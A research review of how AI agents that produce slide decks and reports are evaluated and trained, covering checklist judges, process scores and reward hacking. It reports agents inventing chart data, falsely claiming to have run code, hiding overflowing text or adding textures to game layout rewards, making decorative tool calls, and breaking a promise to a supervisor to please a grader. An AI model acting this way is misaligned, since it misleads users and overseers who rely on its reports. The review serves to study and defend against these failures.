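Small error rates can matter a lot on a checklist. If a judge answers each of the 17 design items in *PresentBench* correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁷) of getting at least one item wrong on a given deck. Each wrong answer changes the total by 1.2 points, not much less than the 1.7 points a deck loses under fidelity for the invented chart. Random errors like these largely cancel out over hundreds of decks, but not when comparing only two.

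Asking the same judge several times would reduce random mistakes, but it would not help if the judge misread the same chart the same way every time. Where possible, a program should do the measuring. It can calculate contrast, find text that runs off the slide and, if the chart is a real chart object, read its values directly and compare them with the sales table. But none of the nine products that Yang and colleagues tested for editability delivered real chart objects, so a judge would have had to read the bars from a picture.

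RAND, an American research organization, writes that existing methods of grading text with language models are biased and agree poorly with experts, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields. Anyone checking whether a medical report is sound should be especially careful with an automatic score.

### Evidence from use

People make decks and reports for a purpose, so the most direct evidence of quality would come from using them. An evaluator could measure how long someone takes to correct a deck, what the audience understands afterwards and whether they make better decisions. The benchmarks described so far offer little such evidence. The *PresentBench* checklist and the scores that Yang and colleagues calculate measure none of the three.

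Correction time is probably the easiest to study. If M is the time a person needs to make the deck without an agent, C is the time to check the agent's version and R is the time to repair it, the agent saves

M − (C + R).

Suppose an analyst would need 240 minutes to make the board deck. Checking the agent's deck against the 34-page report takes 60 minutes, and replacing the invented chart takes 20, so the agent saves 160 minutes. An analyst who skips the check appears to save all 240 but sends the board false figures. A study of correction time must therefore require the same accuracy of every finished deck, or it will favor agents whose errors are hard to notice. Such a study would also show how much time editability saves.

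The quiz by Yang and colleagues comes closest to measuring what an audience understands, but a model takes it. The model can read a crowded slide as easily as a clear one and never has to listen to a speaker at the same time. The quiz therefore tests whether the information is on the slides, but not whether a board member would take it in. A test with real viewers would need correct answers drawn from the source document, because a board could understand slide 7 perfectly and still get the wrong idea about which region sells most if the slide itself is wrong.

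Better decisions are the hardest benefit to measure. A company makes few major decisions, and their results may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Researchers could give similar groups of managers the same deck, with or without one invented chart, and ask which region they would invest in. With enough groups, this would show how much the chart changes the choice, although managers may think less carefully when no real money is at stake.

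Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. An organization changing how it works is stronger evidence of usefulness than a panel saying it would. However, this example covers only one simple step, and someone still has to check the charts. Removing tasks that models can already do also lowers the average score, so a score of 65% slightly understates how much of the original work the models could handle.

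## Does a sound process, or a record of one, mean the work is good?

A slide deck can score well and still contain an invented chart, so evaluators may also check how the agent made it. This works only if agents that follow good procedures usually produce good work, the record shows what the agent actually did, and someone can read that record accurately. The evidence on all three points is mixed, and hardly any of it comes from slides or posters.

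### High compliance and a wrong answer

Gritta and colleagues wrote compliance checklists for 20 research questions, with 133 items in total. A checklist score is the share of required steps that a judge finds in the trajectory. Fifteen of the questions came from GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, and the researchers wrote the other five. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, attempted every question in the same open-source harness.

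One of the new questions is how many points drivers over 28 scored in the Formula 1 race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The agent has to identify the Räikkönen race, find the next one in the calendar, look up its results and the drivers' ages, and add up the points. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest compliance score, 97, but picked the wrong drivers and got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got it right. o3-mini scored 25 and got it wrong. It never checked the calendar, chose the 2013 Australian Grand Prix, and wrote as if it had run the code that adds up the points when it hadn't.

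The wrong answer scored higher because of the weights. Each of these two models seems to have failed only one of the 12 items, but GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for skipping the required calculator, while GPT-4.1-mini lost only 3 for naming the wrong drivers. An expert in a critical field might defend those weights as a measure of risk, but they make the score a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

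The table gives the average weighted compliance and the share of correct answers for all 20 questions.

| Model | Compliance, GAIA | Compliance, new questions | Correct, GAIA | Correct, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 79.6 | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 39.7 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-4.1 did best on every measure, so compliance and success may well be related. But the relationship can be loose. The other two models, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, each answered 8 of the 20 questions correctly, although their average compliance was about 73 and 43 respectively.

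The study is too small to support firm conclusions, since one more correct answer would raise a model's overall accuracy by five percentage points. It also uses models from 2025 and factual questions with a single short answer. It doesn't show whether an agent that follows the recommended steps makes a better-looking slide.

The same thing could happen with the board deck. Suppose the agent runs text-recognition software on the scanned sales table, compares every bar with the extracted figures, and looks at all twelve slides. If the software misreads an 8 as a 3, the agent could pass every item on a reasonable checklist and still give the board the wrong sales figures. It could also look at a crowded slide and see nothing wrong with it.

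### Process scores and the quality of reports

No published study appears to have measured how closely process scores correlate with the quality of decks, posters or web pages. For research reports, *MiroEval* found a correlation of 0.88 between process and report scores across 13 systems.

Part of that correlation is built in, because about half of the process score rates how well the report agrees with the record of the research, and so depends on the report. The other half rates only the research, including its breadth, depth and efficiency. Calculated from the published averages for text-only tasks, the correlation is 0.86 for the whole process score and 0.78 for the research half. MiroMind, which developed the benchmark, also makes three of the 13 systems, including the one that ranks first, but leaving them out only lowers the 0.78 to 0.77.

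The relationship is still strong, but it may mean only that better models are better at both research and writing. There are also clear exceptions, such as Qwen, which ranked third of the 13 for its research but third from the bottom for the quality of its writing and analysis.

The relationship between process and outcome may be weaker on individual tasks. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares rubric scores for agents' trajectories with how often the agents reached the right result. The correlation was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57), or about 13% of the variation. Runs with very high rubric scores were more likely to succeed, but small differences in score meant little. The scores also seemed to reflect the style of the trajectory and which family of models had produced it. Biological data analysis is very different from slide design, but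 a client with one deck needs evidence about individual tasks more than a ranking of systems.

*DeliverBench* (2026) is closer to office work. It scores the files an agent submits after each stage of a professional project, and then the final package. Its "process" score therefore rates intermediate products, and an agent could invent a figure at the first stage and use it consistently in all the others. The benchmark also has only 11 projects. If one agent's stage scores and final scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.85, which is compatible with almost no relationship or a very close one.

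### What the log records and what the agent writes

A trajectory usually contains two kinds of record. The harness logs each tool call and what the tool returned, and the agent writes the rest, including its visible reasoning, progress notes and closing message. For the board deck, the log shows that the PDF reader returned only the sales table's title. The agent could still write in a progress note that it had extracted the sales figures, and a judge who trusted the note would approve a step that never happened.

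o3-mini's imaginary calculation is a real case of this, since its account described running code but the log contained no such call. Leaving something out can be just as misleading. The agent that made up the figures from the bills did not mention this even in its visible reasoning.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports similar problems in scientific work. An agent may describe a method that its logs show it never ran, or claim a result that its code does not produce. A judge can catch this only by comparing the report with the code, data and logs.

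The same paper tests how much this comparison helps. Experts labeled 50 trajectories using a list of 45 types of failure. Claude Opus 5, judging from the transcript alone in a single call, found 63.5% of the failures the experts had found. An agent judge that could open all the files and run code found 80.7%.

The paper measures overall agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

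κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. The judge with the files agreed with the experts on 92.1% of the labels. Most types of failure are absent from any one run, so chance alone would produce about 68% agreement, and κ is (0.921 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.75. The judge with only the transcript agreed on 84.6% of the labels, for a κ of 0.53. The files may not explain the whole difference, because the better judge also had a detailed rubric and a program that rejected weak analyses.

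Even an honest record can be incomplete. *MiroEval* scores how well the main conclusions of a report trace back to the recorded research. The best system scored 63.3 out of 100 and Doubao scored 36.8. Most findings from the research did reach the reports, with scores of up to 87.0 on that measure. The untraceable conclusions could be inventions, facts the model remembered from training, or results of steps the product doesn't display. An evaluator can't tell these apart from the record alone, and treating every gap as fabrication would sometimes penalize an agent for a fact it remembered correctly.

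Logs written by the harness are safer evidence than the agent's account, but they can be wrong, as with the airline records that included the grader's actions. Logs also can't show why an agent did something. If the agent writes that it chose a bar chart to make the regions easier to compare, the log shows only that it drew a bar chart.

### Planted errors that model judges miss

Long trajectories are slow for people to read, so evaluators often have a model read them instead. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested how well this works. They had a language model insert one error into a copy of each trajectory or report from research agents, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators then checked each pair of original and altered copy. The test has 140 errors in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports.

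Fourteen models acted as judges and scored the original and the altered version separately. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows the success rates of five judges, in percent, and the average for all 14.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
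| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Average of 14 judges | 19.6 | 24.6 | 29.6 |

Equal scores count as a failure, so a rate below 50% does not mean that a judge did worse than guessing. A judge that gives both versions 4 out of 5 has missed the error but hasn't preferred the worse version. Still, no model in the table notices errors reliably enough for an evaluator to depend on it. On average, the judges did worse on trajectories than on reports, so an evaluator can't expect a judge that misses faults in a finished report to catch them in the log.

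The best judge also depends on the type of error. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top for tool-use errors but detected fewer than a fifth of the reasoning errors. GPT-5.4 detected 90.9% of what the benchmark calls structural errors in tool use, although, judging from the percentages, there were probably only 11 of these. No judge detected more than 51.9% of the groundedness errors in tool use, probably the category closest to the invented chart.

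Judges did much better when they examined a trajectory one step at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate for reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. But a judge looking at single steps can miss faults that depend on the whole run, such as drifting off topic. Scoring several named qualities separately, instead of giving one overall mark, helped with reports but not reliably with trajectories. When one small model, Qwen3-32B, judged reasoning step by step, scoring qualities separately lowered its success rate from 34.3% to 21.4%.

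The errors in *Time to REFLECT* are small by design, and an agent's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The judges date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

These results look very different from those of Gritta and colleagues, whose GPT-4.1 judge agreed with people on 95.6% of the GAIA checklist items and 98.1% of the new ones. Some of that agreement was easy to achieve, because a judge that always answered yes would have been right on about 83% of the items for GPT-4.1's own runs. But the judge also agreed with people on 94.1% of the items for o3-mini's GAIA runs, where only about half of the answers were yes.

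The kind of question probably explains the difference. With a checklist, the judge looks for something specific, such as whether the agent used a code interpreter to add up the points. In *Time to REFLECT*, the judge has to rate a whole run and find the fault by itself. For the board deck, an evaluator should ask whether the sales figures appear in any tool's output before the charting script, not how careful the agent was. The choice of judge still matters, since o3-mini agreed with people on only 74.1% of the new items.

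### Letting a judge steer the work

Another way to test a process judge is to let it choose the agent's next step. If the judge can recognize good intermediate work, following its choices should lead to better results. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six multi-agent systems. At each stage, the system produced three possible continuations and proceeded with the one the judge rated highest.

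They compared three kinds of verifier: a model judge, a reward model that rates complete answers, and a process reward model that rates intermediate steps. Each verifier checked either every agent's output or every full round of work. The tasks were questions from GAIA and two sets of competition mathematics problems. With six systems, two levels of checking and three sets of tasks, each verifier had 36 chances to improve the average result.

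The model judge improved it in 29 of the 36 cases, the reward model in 22 and the process reward model in 16. The process reward model was built to rate steps, but its developers had trained it on mathematical reasoning by a single model, which looks quite different from a discussion among agents.

Many of the improvements may also be due to chance. In one system, ADAS, the judge raised accuracy on the 2024 mathematics problems from 62.5% to 73.3%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 12.8 points. In another, Debate, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 81.1% when the judge checked every agent's output, but fell to 72.7% when it checked every round. The judge mostly made the systems more consistent on problems they could already solve some of the time, and rarely helped them solve problems they had failed in every run.

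This doesn't show that a process judge will improve an agent that makes decks. The main judge was GPT-5-mini, so a stronger model might choose better. But mathematics problems have right answers, and the first three slides of a deck may be harder to rate because many openings could lead to a good deck.

### When people read the record

People who read the log themselves may not find what they need. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who regularly give agents long tasks. All of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found a programming error that affected the result. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Confirming that an agent followed the plan evidently doesn't show that it carried out each step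 correctly.

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that displays a run as a branching tree. The tree shows what the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out, and links to the resulting files. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat window and a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants had 20 minutes to review each run.

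The standard workspace contained the complete transcript, including the options the agent had ruled out, but participants often couldn't find those options. Their median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 3.8 in the standard workspace and 6.0 in Atlas, and all 14 preferred Atlas for this purpose. Before the study, only two had described reading an agent's output from beginning to end, and 13 had described skimming it for whatever seemed important. Publishing a full log may therefore satisfy a demand for transparency without helping anyone notice an invented chart.

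These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the runs. Suh and colleagues did not test whether participants found more errors, and a clear diagram could make people more confident without making them more accurate. The tree also makes the agent's own reasons for its choices easier to read, even if those reasons are false. For harder questions, such as whether the findings served the research goal, some participants found the two workspaces about equally useful. A better test would plant errors in the runs, as in *Time to REFLECT*, and count how many of those errors people find with each workspace.

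### Looking for causes and risks

Supporters of process evaluation can reply that much of this criticism misunderstands their aim. Gritta and colleagues say their method is meant to score the process, not the correctness of the answer, and they recommend reporting accuracy alongside it. On this view, GPT-4.1-mini earned its 97 by working methodically, and the one item it failed shows where it went wrong. Gritta and colleagues suggest examining any run in which compliance and accuracy diverge. A correct answer with low compliance may come from a shortcut or a leaked solution, while a wrong answer with high compliance may come from a reasoning error or a badly written checklist.

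The claim that holds up best under this narrower aim is that a trajectory can show whether the agent took a particular action, such as uploading the confidential report to an outside website. Checking this requires only a complete log and a precise question.

A trajectory may not reveal what caused a failure. *DoVer*, a method for debugging systems of several agents, argues that reading logs produces only untested guesses about what went wrong. It tests a guess by making a change and checking whether the task then succeeds. For slide 7, a developer who blames the PDF reader could replace it and run the task again. If the agent now draws the right chart, the guess was a good one. But *DoVer* also found that different changes can repair the same failure. Telling the agent to try a second tool whenever the first returns nothing might work just as well, so blaming a single step can be misleading.

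There is less evidence so far that an agent's process predicts risk. Gritta and colleagues consider GPT-4.1-mini safer than o3-mini for critical work because it follows the protocol, which is reasonable if the protocol's steps matter in themselves. However, each model got 12 of the 20 questions wrong, and the study did not measure how much harm those errors would do. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that kept retrying a broken tool gave fewer confident wrong answers, which is some evidence that good habits reduce risk. To test this properly, evaluators would have to score agents' habits on one set of tasks and then count serious errors on another.

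Gritta and colleagues also argue that process checks remain useful when answers change or nobody knows them, because skills such as planning and looking up sources recur across tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* takes this approach to 70 open-ended research tasks, judging the rigor and consistency of the work instead of its agreement with a known result. This can reveal that an agent never ran a method it claimed to use. But it's hard to show that a higher process score on such tasks means better research, because there is no correct result to compare it with. Experts would have to grade the finished work separately, without seeing the log. The same check would be needed before using process scores to choose between two decks.

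## What happens to each score when agents are trained to raise it?

Developers often use the same score to compare agents and then to train them. If the score gives too much credit for polished charts, comparisons will be somewhat inaccurate, but training will teach the agent to make polished charts whether or not it has the data. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score by exploiting a weakness in the grading rather than by improving its work. Scores for the file and scores for the process both have such weaknesses.

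### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a program adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A popular method, GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same task:

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation for the group. The program encourages attempts with a positive A and discourages those with a negative one.

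On a checklist like the one that *PresentBench* publishes for lecture slides, the board deck with the invented chart scored 96.7 and the deck that admitted the gap scored 93.3. Suppose an agent makes eight decks, four of each kind. The average score is 95.0 and the standard deviation is 1.7. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives every deck with invented figures +1 and every honest one −1. A difference of 34 points would give the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. A buyer might ignore a difference of 3.4 points, but training on it would steadily teach the agent to invent data.

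Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, so every step of a run gets the same credit. The step where the agent invented the sales figures is reinforced as much as the step where it read the rest of the report. Process supervision rates each step separately, so it can discourage the first and encourage the second.

The research organization Ought (2022) argued for supervising process. For example, a developer could train an AI business adviser on the returns from its decisions, or on whether a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers those decisions good in advance. The supervisor's approval is available even when nobody will know the outcome for years, as with long-range forecasts. Training on approval also gives the system less to gain from gaming a measure of the outcome. One objection is that supervisors have limited time and might do better to spend it on defining good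 outcomes. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the idea is now also called MONA, or "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

Early evidence came from mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding each reasoning step, but left more mistakes in the reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways to pick the best of many solutions, using either a model that rated whole solutions or one that rated each step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes the step-rating model as much more reliable, but says it is unknown how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

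There is good reason to doubt that the mathematics results extend to design. A grader can check whether a line of algebra follows from the previous one without seeing what comes later, but whether a deck should open with the company's weakest region may depend on the next eleven slides, and two experts might disagree even after seeing them. A grader can still check some steps in isolation, such as whether a figure came from the report, so the mathematics results are more relevant to facts than to storyline or layout.

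### What a checklist leaves out

Checklist scores are easy to use as rewards. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains agents to write research reports, using a weighted checklist score as the reward. A model judge scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and items with negative weights subtract points for faults.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. Random errors largely cancel out, but a bias toward long answers, or toward answers that include a statement that they meet every requirement, pushes the model in the same direction each time.

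*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on medical and science questions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers. At each stage, the researchers looked at the checklist items that the model had just started to earn credit for. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

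Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied the required content without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. For the board deck, an item might ask for sales by region with the report's figures, and a judge might pass slide 7 just because it has a chart of sales by region.

Part of the problem remained even with the stronger judge. After a model was trained with it on medical questions, the three outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete (up 1.07 points on a 7-point scale), but less accurate (down 0.85) and much less concise (down 2.91).

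The checklists partly explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met 42.5% of the content items, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the items about avoiding faults, down from 51.6%. With those weights, the gain adds roughly 13 points to a score out of 100, while the loss subtracts less than 0.2. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Their results come from answers to questions, not decks, and from one training run per setting.

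### Siding with the grader

As well as learning to write too much, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, the model behaves like one that serves the user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by creating a conflict between what the grader rewards and what users prefer. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on made-up memos, news articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. For a second copy, they stated the reverse. If each copy writes in the style that its grader supposedly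 rewards, the model is following the grader.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. There was little change in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and in 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version broke its promise in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively.

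Højmark and colleagues did not study slides, posters or reports, so their results suggest a risk for document agents but do not measure it. For example, an agent that learned that its grader sees only pictures of the slides might take less care over the figures in them.

### Training on slides and reports

In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash to make slides and had people and an outside model check the result. A program calculated the rewards from four properties of each slide: whether it had the standard 16:9 shape, how much of it was empty, whether elements collided, and whether the content was balanced around the center. The model wrote one slide at a time from the request, background material and earlier slides. For comparison, they also trained versions with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The last three columns of the table give average ratings.

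| Version | Correct shape | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36% | 4.65 | 3.99 | 3.31 |
| Rewarded by GPT-5-mini from the slide's code | 64% | 4.64 | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| Rewarded by GPT-5-mini from a picture | 45% | 4.75 | 4.03 | 3.35 |
| Rewarded by layout rules | 75% | 4.73 | 4.04 | 3.44 |
| Layout rules, each reward scaled separately | 85% | 4.77 | 4.06 | 3.56 |

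People's ratings rose from 3.31 to 3.56 with the best method, so the training did more than raise the formula scores. There is also a faint sign that one model became fitted to its judge's preferences. GPT-5-mini rated the version it had trained on pictures only 0.03 points above the basic version trained on layout rules, while GPT-5.2 and the human raters put the basic version ahead by only 0.01 and 0.08 points.

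The human raters judged layout, not facts, so this training could have rewarded an invented chart as much as a real one. The model also exploited the formulas by hiding overflowing content to keep slides in the right shape, and by adding textured backgrounds so that the program would not count empty areas as empty. The researchers changed the program to ignore these tricks. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another model's training, describes similar behavior, including cutting off text that was too long. On the board deck, the missing text could be the sentence where the agent says it couldn't read the table.

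In one run, Pan and colleagues removed the penalty for moving too far from the original model. The total reward was 3.89, compared with 3.35 with the penalty, which made this their best run by rewards alone. But the model replaced most of its designs with a few conservative templates, a result the researchers considered clearly undesirable.

Other developers use similar rules. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) adds font readability to the same four properties. In *Learning to Present* (2026), one part of the reward depends on how many slides there are, what share of them a program can display, and whether the required code is present. Twelve nearly empty slides could get full marks for that part, though a model judge also rates their appearance.

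*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write research reports, using a reward that gives 50% of the weight to a checklist, 20% each to format and citations, and 10% to the use of search tools. The model's average score on three public benchmarks rose from 60.8 before reinforcement learning to 68.3 afterwards, so the gain carried over to judges that had no part in the training. However, the benchmarks also rely partly on checklists and may share the weaknesses of the training checklist. Training for longer on the same data brought no further benefit and sometimes made the results worse.

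### Rewarding each version of a website

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) rewards every step of a run. In each step, the agent writes code, and a program starts the website and takes a screenshot. A vision-language model rates the site's appearance and suggests improvements. If the page looks good enough, another agent clicks through the site to test its functions. The reward for the step is the sum of the scores for appearance and function.

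The researchers first trained a small coding model on about 700 example runs, then trained it with these rewards on 500 requests for websites. The table shows the share of function tests passed, counting partial passes as half, and the average rating for appearance.

| Training | Tests passed | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Example runs only | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Whole run rewarded for its best step | 42.5% | 3.5 |
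| Each step rewarded for its own score | 45.4% | 3.7 |
| Each step also credited with later scores | 38.7% | 3.5 |

Rewarding each step for its own score raised the pass rate by 6.5 percentage points over the example runs and by 2.9 points over rewarding the whole run. The 2.9-point gain is about 19 of the 647 tests, and the paper gives only one result per method, so part of that gain may be chance. The last row shows that step rewards can fail to help if the program assigns credit badly.

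The vision-language model that supplied feedback during training also ran the final function tests, so the agent may partly have learned to score well with that model. The evidence on appearance is more independent, because the final ratings came from GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The trained models also wrote more files and more lines of code. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign of more complex websites, but padding would also increase both counts.

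These rewards come at every step, but they grade the current state of the website, not how carefully the agent works. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer rewarded good conduct, for example with a compliance score.

### Diligence for show

If a compliance checklist gives points for rendering all twelve slides and looking at them, an agent can earn the points by rendering the slides and changing nothing. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) warns of such "ritualistic behaviors" in software work, for example an agent that runs the same test several times because the judge rewards repeated attempts at a repair. The paper does not report how often this happens.

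*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes research agents whose tool calls become "largely decorative". The agents search, but changing the search results does not change their answers. One earlier agent also used a narrower range of tools as training went on.

A habit that predicts good work may stop predicting it once agents are rewarded for the habit. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, persistent retries were associated with fewer confident wrong answers, but if a developer rewarded retries, an agent could earn points most easily by repeating the same failing call. Rewarding the gradual file history that *IdeaTrail* checks for could teach an agent to write a skeleton first even when it has the whole deck ready.

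Rewarding revision could encourage agents to make mistakes. If the reward is the improvement from the first draft to the final deck, and the final deck is worth 85 points, an agent earns 5 points for starting with a draft worth 80 but 35 for starting with one worth 50. Training would therefore favor planting faults and then fixing them. No one appears to have measured whether agents that make decks or posters do this.

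Developers can design the reward to limit the problem. Wang, Friedland and colleagues give each stage of a run the reward

r = a + cb,

where a is 1 if the whole task succeeded and −1 if it failed, b is 1 if the stage met its goals and −1 if it didn't, and c is 0.5 for successful tasks and 0.2 for failed ones. A good stage in a failed task gets −0.8 and a bad stage in a successful task gets 0.5, so good conduct can't make up for failure. A separate check for pointless repetition can only take points away. For the board deck, all this would depend on a final check that counts the invented chart as a failure.

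Ma and colleagues instead test whether the agent relied on its evidence. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and cite them by number. The training program then damages the cited evidence and measures how far the agent's probability of calling it helpful falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, this part of the reward is 0.6, and if it stays at 0.9, this part is zero. The researchers report that the method reduces decorative tool use in question answering.

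### Defenses and the evidence for them

Held-out judges, which grade the work but never supply the reward, have the most direct support. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps to measure how far the training judge overrates the work. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's scores were still rising near the end of training, but results on an outside test peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its gain on that test, so a developer tracking those results would have known when to stop training.

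A held-out judge with the same checklist will still miss whatever the checklist omits, so at least one judge should work without it. Developers also need to avoid using the held-out judge to select models. A developer who tries fifty training runs and keeps the one that judge scores highest has started to optimize for that judge too.

Spot checks against sources can catch factual errors that judges of appearance can't see. Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports and tested whether the original still scored higher than the altered version. The original failed to score higher in 6.1% of cases when the checklist came from source documents, and in 13.2% when a model had written it from the request and a search. This supports basing checks on sources, but it does not show that occasional checks during training would stop an agent from misstating facts.

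In principle, rare checks could be enough. Suppose a checker compares a random share q of the decks with their sources and gives 0 to any that contain invented figures. A deck with the invented chart then scores 96.7 × (1 − q) on average, which is lower than the 93.3 for the deck without it once q is above 3.5%, or about one deck in 28. If the checker catches only half of the inventions, q has to be about 7%. This would need to be tested in real training, where a model may learn little from a penalty it rarely receives.

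Developers can also keep the trajectory out of the reward and read it only for diagnosis. If nothing in the trajectory earns points, the agent has less to gain from faking diligence in it. Ma and colleagues note that monitoring a model's reasoning during training can lead the model to disguise it. The trajectory is useful for diagnosis, but the reasoning written there can be incomplete. In tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues examined discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of runs. They took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so their written reasoning probably missed some cases.

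When only the finished work is graded, training still rewards any shortcut that the grade misses. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that pass their tests after looking up a published fix, and it monitors their trajectories during training to discourage this. None of these studies compares training that rewards the process with otherwise identical training in which developers only read the log, so the case for using the log for diagnosis and not for reward rests mainly on argument. A reasonable compromise would be to penalize the few actions that are harmful in themselves, such as uploading a company's confidential report, and to use the rest of the log only for diagnosis.
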